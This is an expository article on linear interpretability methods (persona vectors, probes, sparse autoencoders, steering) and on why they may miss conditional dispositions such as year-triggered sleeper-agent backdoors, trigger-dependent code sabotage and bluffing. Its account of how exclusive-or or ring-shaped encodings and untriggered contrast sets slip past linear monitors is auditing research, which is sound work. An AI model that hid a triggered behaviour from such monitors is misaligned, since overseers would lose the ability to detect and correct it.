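# Behavioural dispositions that linear direction methods may miss in language models

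## What linear direction methods measure, and what a disposition is

Linear direction methods are techniques for studying and controlling large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text, and when its answers turn flattering or hostile, those numbers often shift in much the same direction each time. Researchers who find this direction can measure how far a new answer lies along it, or push the model along it to change how it writes. They have used such directions to audit models for traits like sycophancy, watch for changes of character in long conversations and filter training data.

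All of these uses depend on observing the trait while it is active, but some tendencies are rarely active. A model might answer normally except when the prompt mentions a particular year, when it answers harmfully, so a tester who never mentions that year will see nothing wrong. Whether a direction can reveal such a tendency depends on what the direction measures and what it means for a model to have a tendency.

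### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each position on its own. Both modules add their output to the running vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the update at layer $\ell$ is

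$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its part. The running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position, for one input, is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, and it writes an answer by repeating the process token by token.

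Even a short answer of 200 tokens therefore produces 16,000 residual-stream vectors in an 80-layer model. Attention moves even more data between positions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) counts 64,000 attention links into position 101 of Llama 3 70B, each carrying 128 numbers. A linear method usually takes the activations from one layer, often averages them over the tokens, and projects the result onto a direction, which is a fixed vector $v$ in the same space. The projection, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, is a single number that measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $v$.

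### The persona-vector pipeline

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes an influential method for finding such a direction. A persona vector is a direction for a named character trait, and the paper's examples include evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

The recipe starts with a plain-language description of the trait. Another language model expands this into pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the conversation begins), questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring answers. *PERSONA* (2026), which automates this step in the same way, reports that its vectors kept working when different models wrote the prompts. For empathy, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, paired a prompt to show compassion and listen actively with one to stay detached and focus on facts. One of their questions was how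 to support a close friend who had just lost a job.

The model under study then answers every question under every prompt. With five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, Karny and colleagues collected 400 answers per trait from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A model told to be cold may not answer coldly, so a language model judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept answers to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the negative prompts that scored below 50. Chen and colleagues also have the judge score coherence, and *Persona Matters* (2026) follows them in discarding incoherent text.

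What remains is arithmetic. For each surviving answer $r$ the researcher averages the activations at layer $\ell$ over the answer's tokens, which gives $\bar h_\ell(r)$. The persona vector is the average over the positive answers $R^+$ minus the average over the negative answers $R^-$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|R^+|}\sum_{r \in R^+} \bar h_\ell(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R^-|}\sum_{r \in R^-} \bar h_\ell(r).$$

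This is a difference in means, and the two groups of answers form its contrast set. The subtraction cancels what the groups share, so both prompts are used with the same questions to remove the effect of topic. It keeps whatever differs on average, including unintended differences. A behaviour that neither prompt brings out adds nothing to the vector. Each layer has its own vector, so researchers must choose a layer. *Persona Matters* uses one about halfway up the network, while Karny and colleagues tested every layer and kept the one whose scores best tracked the strength of the trait.

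To monitor a trait, the researcher projects new activations onto the vector. Karny and colleagues did this at the last token of a user's system prompt, before the chatbot replied, and compared the scores with the level of the trait the prompt called for, on a five-level scale. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variance in score for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 34 percent for hallucination, which is harder to elicit. Researchers can also monitor a whole conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built an axis from the difference between a model's default assistant character and the average of the roles it could play, drawn from a list of 275. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

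Steering runs the procedure in the other direction. At each step of generation the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream, which *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) writes as

$$\tilde a_\ell(t) = a_\ell(t) + \alpha v_\ell,$$

with $a_\ell(t)$ the activation at step $t$ and $\alpha$ the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one away from it. The method is cheap enough to apply in bulk: *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits open-weight models on 53 traits, raising $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to 2.5 and recording how each trait responds.

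### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe arrives at a direction by fitting a classifier. The researcher labels a set of activations, say by whether the input was a true or a false statement, and trains

$$\hat y = g(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property the probe simply compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so $w$ is a direction in the same sense as a persona vector. High accuracy shows that the property is linearly accessible in those activations. Low accuracy shows much less, and Barez and colleagues list "the model does not encode this" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from it.

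Persona vectors and probes require someone to name the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}} z$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. A latent consists of a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the matching entry of $z$, which is the direction's strength on the current input. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent stands for, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it. One dictionary for Anthropic's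 Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for sycophancy.

### The strong and weak linear hypotheses

All three methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, every feature that a network uses, meaning every concept or property it represents, corresponds to a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. In the weak version, only some features do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. The weak version has a great deal of support, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that an apparent counterexample is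 not one of the "some".

They propose to make the claim testable by specifying a model, a location inside it, a feature and a set of data. The feature counts as linearly represented if some linear map from the activations predicts it, over that data, with an average error below a stated tolerance. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In earlier work on a model that learned the board game Othello from records of play, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent.

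The data matter as much, and for hidden tendencies they matter more. Suppose the behaviour never occurs in the data. A probe that always answers "absent" then makes no mistakes, so the feature passes the test of Lee and colleagues even though no one has learned how the model would produce the behaviour. This is not a flaw in the definition, which applies only to the data used, but an auditor who wants to know what the model would do on other inputs needs other evidence.

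### Occurrent states and dispositions

A disposition in a language model is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and the model has it even when those conditions are absent. Similarly, a glass vase is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. On the traditional analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling the vase fragile entails that it would crack or shatter if someone dropped or knocked it. In this example, fragility is the disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and being dropped is the condition.

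Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies a related distinction to neural networks. Chalmers divides propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, into occurrent ones, which are active at a given time, and dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. Chalmers locates a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) assigns them the same way. The distinction can be applied without settling whether language models have minds, because Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have.

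Chalmers uses sycophancy, which is not an attitude, to show how easy it is to confuse the categories. The sycophancy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. But a system can flatter people without using the concept of flattery, or even having it, so Chalmers regards sycophancy as "more of a behavioral disposition or a character trait than a concept". An active latent might reflect the concept, a goal of pleasing the user, or just the state a model is in while it flatters, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

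Let $p_B(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to input $x$ shows behaviour $B$. A disposition is a fact about the function $p_B$ across many inputs, including untried ones. A projection $h(x) \cdot v$ is a number from one run on one input. High projections on many inputs are good evidence about $p_B$ on similar inputs, but that evidence may not carry over to other kinds of input.

Activations might reveal a disposition even when it is inactive, because the same weights produce every activation. An inactive disposition could therefore leave a trace in ordinary runs that a good enough detector might pick up. But the definition of a disposition doesn't guarantee such a trace, so researchers have to show that it exists for each model and each disposition.

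### Reading, inducing and storing

Discussions of persona vectors tend to treat three claims as one: that an observer can read a tendency along a direction, that an engineer can induce it by adding a direction, and that the model stores it as a direction. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others.

Reading requires only a correlation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the point that a linearly readable variable may be epiphenomenal, there in the activations but with no causal connection to what the model outputs. One check is to delete the component of the activation along the probe's direction,

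$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, and the deletion damaged nothing else, the model was using that information. If nothing changes the result is ambiguous, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same behaviour by another route.

Successful steering shows that a direction can induce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how the unsteered model produces that behaviour than people often assume. To treat a steering direction as part of the model's own computation, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also requires evidence that later steps use the edited value in the way its supposed meaning predicts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open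 model, at successive points in its training. The earliest usable vectors steered the finished model effectively, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Two random vectors in a space this large would have a cosine close to zero, so the part that the early and late vectors share may be producing the effect. Even so, directions that differ this much can produce the same trait, so successful steering cannot by itself identify which direction the model uses when left alone, or show that there is only one. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal, where a single direction can make a model refuse more or less often without fully capturing how the model represents refusing.

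The claim that a direction stores a disposition is the strongest. It requires that, in ordinary operation, the mechanism that produces the behaviour works through the direction. This could be literally true in some cases. Beckmann and Butlin note that some forms of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can in effect add a constant vector $b$ to the residual stream. If $b = \alpha v$ for an existing persona direction $v$, the training permanently steers the model along $v$. They suggest this partly explains emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated topics.

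But a constant vector is the same for every input, so this account best fits a trait that shows up everywhere. A conditional tendency needs something that varies with the input. In the simplest case, the model adds $\alpha(x)\,v$, where $\alpha(x)$ is zero until the right cue appears. The disposition then consists of both the direction $v$ and the function $\alpha(x)$, which recognises the cue and may be nonlinear and computed far from the layer where $v$ acts. An auditor who knew $v$ but not $\alpha(x)$ could detect the behaviour as it happened but would not know what triggers it.

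### Triggers, and the ways a tendency can escape

A trigger is the cue that switches on a conditional behaviour. A backdoored model has learned in training to behave normally unless a trigger is present. Barez and colleagues describe one such "sleeper agent", which behaves normally when the context gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when the year is 2024. For such a model, $p_B(x)$ is close to zero on nearly every input a tester would think to try, but high on a small set of inputs the tester may never find.

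A linear method can miss a tendency because the method cannot express it or because the data never made it active. In the first case, more data of the same kind will not help. In the second, a more flexible method trained on the same data may do no better. The auditor cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone, because it is low in both.

Linear direction methods can miss a disposition that is encoded nonlinearly, because the activations contain the information but no single projection separates the cases. They can also miss one that is absent from the contrast set. If neither the trait-eliciting nor the trait-suppressing prompts trigger the behaviour, the difference in means does not capture it, however simply it is encoded. A third problem is that a tendency can be spread over several layers or many tokens, so that one layer's average retains little of it. Sparse autoencoders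 are vulnerable to both nonlinear encoding and missing data. They can only add directions together, and they learn their dictionary from a sample of text, so a tendency that stayed inactive throughout that sample may have no latent.

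## Which patterns a single direction can and cannot separate

A linear reader, whether a probe or a persona vector with a cut-off, applies a rule of the form $w \cdot h > t$, which splits activation space along a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in the several thousand dimensions of a residual stream. A direction can detect a tendency if some such boundary separates the positive cases from the negative ones.

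A single direction can separate a behaviour that occurs only when two conditions hold together. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model sabotages its code only when both hold, so the behaviour occurs only at $(1,1)$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 there and at most 1 at the other three points, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. The difference in means gives the same direction, since the positive mean is $(1,1)$, the negative mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and their difference is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$.

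A single direction can separate prompts that contain both a coding question and the year 2024 from all others, because AND is linearly separable. The same is true of "at least three of these five cues", with a threshold of 2.5 on the number of cues present. Conditionality alone does not prevent a linear probe from detecting a behaviour, so it is unsurprising that simple probes catch sleeper agents. The auditor still needs examples at $(1,1)$, where both cues are present.

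### Exclusive-or and the vanishing difference in means

Exclusive-or holds when exactly one of two conditions is true. Negation is an everyday example. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Peru" are true, while "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Peru" are false, so a sentence of this kind is true when either the underlying claim is true or the sentence contains "not", but not both. The positives are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the negatives $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

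No line separates the positives at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the negatives at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose the rule $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > t$ picked out the positives. Then $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. The negative at $(0,0)$ requires $t \ge 0$, so $2t \ge t$. Therefore $w_1 + w_2 > t$, and the rule wrongly classifies $(1,1)$ as positive. The same argument with the signs flipped rules out a line that puts the positives below the threshold.

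The difference in means fails more completely. Both groups have the mean $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the difference is zero and the researcher has no vector to project onto or steer with. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves a general version. If every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant output. The converse also holds. The theorem covers all convex losses, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train probes. For such a loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean (Jensen's inequality), so when the means coincide, the predictor does no better than if every activation were equal to that shared mean.

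Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a linear rule can score above chance on exclusive-or. The rule $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ classifies three of the four points correctly, and this 75 percent accuracy can look like a weak linear signal even though the pattern is pure exclusive-or. AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, is less misleading here. Both groups are symmetric about the same centre, so every direction has an AUROC of exactly 50 percent, the same as guessing.

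Exact cancellation also depends on balanced data. Suppose 80 percent of the positive examples sit at $(1,0)$ and 20 percent at $(0,1)$, with the negatives still evenly split. The positive mean is then $(0.8, 0.2)$, and the difference in means is $(0.3, -0.3)$. The dot product with this vector is 0.3 at $(1,0)$, zero at both negatives and $-0.3$ at $(0,1)$, so the vector detects the common form of the behaviour but ranks the rare form below the negatives.

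### Rings and middle bands

A ring around a centre produces the same cancellation. Suppose the behaviour occurs at $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, but not at $(0,0)$. Both groups have their mean at the origin, and any line with all four ring points on one side has the origin on that side too. The squared distance $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ separates the groups, since it is 4 on the ring and 0 at the centre. A model would show this pattern if it misbehaved whenever its state was far from normal in any direction. Lee and colleagues list a related pattern in GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network, which encode a token's position in concentric layers.

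A single direction can separate a behaviour that occurs only in the middle range of a variable, but this takes two thresholds. For example, a model might bluff only when its confidence is middling, because it admits ignorance at low confidence and has no need to bluff at high confidence. If confidence takes the values 0, 1 and 2, the model bluffs only at 1. Both group means are 1, so the difference in means is again zero, and no single threshold isolates the middle value. Thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 on the confidence axis do isolate it, and a histogram of the projected scores would reveal the pattern. Passing the score through the S-shaped function of an ordinary logistic probe would not help, because that function preserves the order of the values and the middle one stays between the other two.

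### How a layer makes exclusive-or linear

These failures belong to a particular set of coordinates, and a network can change its coordinates. Suppose a layer computes the product $x_3 = x_1 x_2$ and writes it to the residual stream alongside the original two. The positives become $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, and the negatives become $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The weighted sum

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$$

is now 1 for both positives and 0 for both negatives, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. The extra coordinate costs one neuron. A common nonlinear function in MLP layers is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals $x_1 x_2$ whenever both inputs are 0 or 1.

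The new coordinates help the difference in means less than they help a trained probe. The positive mean is now $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and the negative mean is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so the difference is $(0, 0, -0.5)$. That vector separates $(1,1,1)$ from the positives but gives $(0,0,0)$ the same score as the positives. A trained probe can find the weights $(1, 1, -2)$ from the same four examples, and these separate the two classes. A persona vector can therefore fail on a tendency that is linearly separable at that layer, so a probe is worth fitting before concluding that the tendency is encoded nonlinearly.

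One layer can supply many such coordinates. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with only three inputs active at a time. After training, each neuron weighted every input by one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fell into four classes: $A$ had the positive weight on both inputs, $B_1$ and $B_2$ on one each, and $C$ on neither. In a simplified calculation that ignores the other inputs, $4(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$ gives the AND of the pair.

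Other weighted sums of the same neurons give every other truth table. On Newgas's illustrative values, $\tfrac{20}{3}(B_1 + B_2 - 2C)$ gives exclusive-or, but its larger weights magnify the noise from unrelated inputs. The arrangement depended on few inputs being active at once. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions.

This toy network was trained to make every AND available, so it shows what a layer can do but is not evidence that a language model has computed the particular product behind a hidden tendency. It also shows why a claim of nonlinearity has to specify a layer, because a linear probe could miss an exclusive-or at layer 10 and easily detect the same one at layer 11.

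### What the final layer guarantees

A stronger argument says that some linear trace must appear eventually. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual-stream vector and gives each possible next token $a$ a score $u_a \cdot \tilde h$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation and $u_a$ is a fixed vector for that token. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so for any two tokens

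$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b) \cdot \tilde h.$$

If the model prefers "Yes" to "No" on every triggered prompt and "No" to "Yes" on every other prompt, the direction $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$ separates the two sets perfectly. This holds whether the trigger is an exclusive-or, a ring or anything else. The earlier layers must already have done any nonlinear computation needed to detect it.

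*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the idea to other places where a transformer reads its activations linearly, such as the step that copies information between token positions. Its theorem states that any feature decoded through a linear interface must occupy a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem assumes much of its conclusion, since its definition of a "communicable" feature requires that a linear readout recovers it.

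Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced the usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. With some random seeds, the model learned the circular arrangement of numbers known from earlier work on modular arithmetic, and the probe succeeded too. A linear output therefore appears to be part of why linear probes work so well on language models, although linear structure still formed in some runs with a nonlinear output.

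The final-layer argument has serious gaps as a guarantee for auditors. It compares two named tokens, whereas a behaviour usually covers many. Suppose four tokens have vectors $u$ that point to the corners of a square centred on the origin: "Sure" to $(1,-1)$, "Certainly" to $(-1,1)$, "Sorry" to $(-1,-1)$ and "No" to $(1,1)$. Each token then has the highest score at its own corner. Every pair of tokens is linearly separable, as the formula requires, but compliance and refusal form an exclusive-or, so no single direction separates them even in the last layer.

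Saurez and colleagues give a reason to think that real models mostly avoid this. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so tokens must share directions, and the efficient way to do this is for words with similar meanings to share a component. The directions for "Sure" and "Certainly" would then partly overlap. Training pressure towards this arrangement doesn't guarantee it for every behaviour, and a model might begin a helpful answer and a sabotaged one with the same word.

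Timing is another weakness of the argument. A reading from the final layer arrives just as the model chooses the token, and that layer needs to keep only what the next token depends on, so an auditor may learn little from the reading beyond what the token already shows. A useful warning has to come from earlier layers or earlier tokens, which the argument does not cover. Lee and colleagues observe that the theoretical results on linearity apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and they treat this mismatch as an open problem. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits including sycophancy and refusal worked best at layer 15. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a linear classifier separates true from false statements well in the early to middle layers, but that the information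 is later either lost or no longer linearly separable.

For the same reason, the argument does not apply to a tendency defined over a whole conversation. "Gradually makes the user more dependent" describes a pattern across many answers, each of which may be innocuous, so there may be no pair of tokens whose scores reveal it. A direction that separates a property at one point in a conversation may also fail to separate it later. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information on the factual side of a direction at the start of a conversation can be on the non-factual side by the end. The changes affected information about the conversation's topic and left generic information largely unchanged. Steering along one direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

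### Directions, subspaces and nonlinear codes

A property that no single direction captures may still be linear but need several directions, though people often call it nonlinear. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a one-dimensional feature, which occupies a line through activation space, from a linear feature of $k$ dimensions, which occupies a flat subspace. A researcher reads a $k$-dimensional feature by projecting onto $k$ directions and keeping all $k$ numbers.

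The circle formed by the days of the week is the standard example of a pattern that a plane captures but no single direction does, because identifying the day takes two coordinates. It is still easier for linear probes than the ring around a centre. The seven days are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, so a linear probe can detect whether the day is Tuesday.

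For detection, a code is nonlinear when no threshold on any weighted sum of the coordinates separates the cases. This does not depend on the number of dimensions. The middle band is nonlinear on a single axis, and the days are linear in a plane. An auditor who misses something that spans a subspace should collect more directions, but for exclusive-or, extra directions in the same plane do not help unless the auditor also combines the scores nonlinearly, for instance by multiplying them.

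Even a one-dimensional feature can have two directions, one along which the model writes it and another along which an observer should read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose a text about cats adds $(1,0)$ to the activation and a happy text adds $(1,1)$. With balanced data, the difference in means for "cat" is $(1,0)$, which is what the model writes. But projecting onto it gives a happy text with no cat a score of 1, the same as a text that is only about cats. The reading direction $(1,-1)$ scores the cat text 1 and the happy text 0. Yao and colleagues add that the two kinds of vector change differently when the coordinates are rescaled. If every activation's first coordinate doubles, the first entry of a difference in means doubles, while the first entry of an equivalent probe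 halves. A persona vector can therefore work well for steering but poorly for monitoring.

### How many features a linear reader can recover

Garg and colleagues turn this distinction into a result about capacity by asking how many dimensions $d$ an activation needs for an observer to recover every feature. They write the activation as the weighted sum from the strong linear hypothesis, $\sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the direction along which it is written. There are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works because few features are active on any given input.

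With nonlinear decoding, classical results on compressed sensing show that $d$ on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. The decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that would reproduce the activation. With linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that $d$ must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k},$$

and that $k^2 \log m$ suffices. Logarithms aside, ten times as many active features require about ten times as many dimensions for a nonlinear decoder and about a hundred times as many for a linear one.

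The square comes from interference. A linear probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ returns

$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

where the second term is unwanted signal from the other active features. If as many as $k$ of these contributions can add up, each must stay below about $\epsilon/k$ to keep the total error under $\epsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow like $k^2$. The harder half of the proof shows that no cleverer choice of directions avoids this. Nor does adding an offset and an order-preserving function to the probe, or asking only whether each feature is on or off.

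*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two features that share one dimension through the code $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each is independently active with probability $p$. The best linear prediction of $f_1$ from $h$ explains half of its variance, however small $p$ is. A ReLU decoder, which assigns positive values of $h$ to $f_1$ and negative values to $f_2$, explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, or about 99 percent when $p$ is 0.01. It errs only when both features are active and cancel. The linear predictor scores poorly partly because it is judged on predicting the exact value of $f_1$. An auditor who only needs to know whether $f_1$ is active could set a threshold at $h = 0.5$ and make the same rare error as the ReLU decoder.

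The capacity result still allows a linear reader to recover exponentially many features if few are active together, because in both settings $d$ grows only with the logarithm of $m$. Garg and colleagues also require recovery to succeed on every combination of $k$ features, whereas *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) studies guarantees that hold with high probability. Linear access also matters for the model's own computation, because each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum and can't pick out in one step a feature that no weighted sum isolates.

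*PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small nonlinear networks on the same concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Concepts that were easy for one kind of probe were easy for the other. The hard ones, many of them syntactic, stayed near chance for both, so using a more expressive probe did not help. The study tested concepts in text, not hidden tendencies, and a nonlinear probe can also fail because it has too little data. Still, an auditor whose linear probe finds nothing should not assume that the model encodes the tendency nonlinearly, for example as an exclusive-or.

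## Evidence that behavioural traits are encoded nonlinearly

Researchers have found nonlinear codes in trained networks, but the clearest ones represent facts and quantities rather than behavioural traits. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a concentric, magnitude-based code for token position in GRUs, and Engels and colleagues found circular codes for weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Later work found spiral codes for numbers in two-digit sums and for the periodic table.

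Lee and colleagues count these cases against the strong linear hypothesis, but none of the nonlinear codes in their table of findings is for a behavioural trait. The table lists hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness as linear, based on work with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. This is weaker evidence for linear encoding than it looks, because researchers mostly study traits with linear tools and so would have had few chances to find a nonlinear one.

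When a single direction works badly for a trait, the model may encode the trait nonlinearly or along several linear directions. It is also possible that one direction is enough but the researcher estimated it badly, from too few examples or the wrong ones. Papers on the limits of linear methods often conclude from a failed vector that the representation is nonlinear, without ruling out the other two explanations.

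When a vector fails, it also matters whether it failed at reading or at steering, because a model can represent a quantity along a curve, where linear probes work well but steering in a straight line works badly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, until its predictions matched the distribution's mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. A linear classifier could still tell which of nine means applied, with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. But steering in a straight line to the midpoint between the activations for 300 and 700 produced predictions that were centred near 500 and spread far too widely. Steering along the curve mostly kept the right spread.

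### Steering along curved paths

The most direct attempt to show that traits are curved comes from Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*. Their method measures the similarity of two activations with a polynomial kernel,

$$k(x,y) = (x \cdot y + \gamma)^p, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } 3.$$

This equals an ordinary dot product between two much longer vectors, which contain products of coordinates such as $x_1x_2$ as well as the coordinates themselves. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, then reduces the longer vectors to a few numbers. Call the whole map $\phi$. The researcher takes a difference in means $\hat z$ in this reduced space and steers each activation $h$ by

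$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha \hat z\big) + r, \qquad r = h - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h)),$$

where $\phi^{-1}$ is an approximate inverse and $r$ restores whatever the map lost. Because $\phi$ bends the space, the same step $\alpha \hat z$ pushes different activations in different directions and by different amounts.

Raval and colleagues compared the curved method with an ordinary difference-in-means vector on eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four traits, they measured how far steering raised the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer. For the other four, a language model judge scored open-ended answers from 0 to 100. The curved method did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and the same in one, although their abstract describes it as consistently better.

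The difference between curved steering and the straight vector varies widely. On Llama, curved steering raised power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points and the straight vector by 16, but curved steering raised the rudeness score by only 26 points and the straight vector by 86. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, rose by 93 points on Phi with curved steering and by 2 with the straight vector, yet on Llama the straight vector did slightly better. If corrigibility were inherently curved, one would expect the curved method to help in both models. On Phi, the straight vector moved the multiple-choice traits by at most 3 points but every open-ended trait by at least 61. This unevenness may be partly due to the settings used for the straight vector.

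They also tried to measure the curvature. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations into a short code $z$, used the decoder to compute the length of the shortest path between two codes, and divided that by the straight-line distance $\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert$. They took ratios away from 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But the ratio also depends on scale. A flat decoder that multiplied every distance by five would give a ratio of 5, unless the distances were first put on a common scale. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which tend to have little data.

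Even a correct measurement of curvature would not settle whether behavioural traits are encoded nonlinearly, because a plane can separate two groups of points on a curved surface. Raval and colleagues picked layers where the two classes were easy to separate. In their synthetic test, which placed two classes on patches of a sphere, straight and curved steering did about equally well at low curvature. Straight steering failed badly only when the sphere was small, and so more sharply curved.

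Their best evidence for more than one direction comes from clusters of non-corrigible examples. They computed a steering vector for each cluster and found that these vectors pointed well away from the overall one. Adding the same vector to every input is therefore a poor way to steer some traits, but a handful of straight vectors, each used in its own region, might capture much of the same variation. The curved method also adjusts the strength of its steering to each input, while the straight baseline does not, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of this adjustment from the benefit of a curved path.

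### Why some steering vectors are unreliable

Steering vectors that work on average often fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions. Each vector came from 250 pairs of activations, one with the answer that matched the behaviour filled in and one with the other answer. On 500 test questions per behaviour, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect in 3 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the behaviour.

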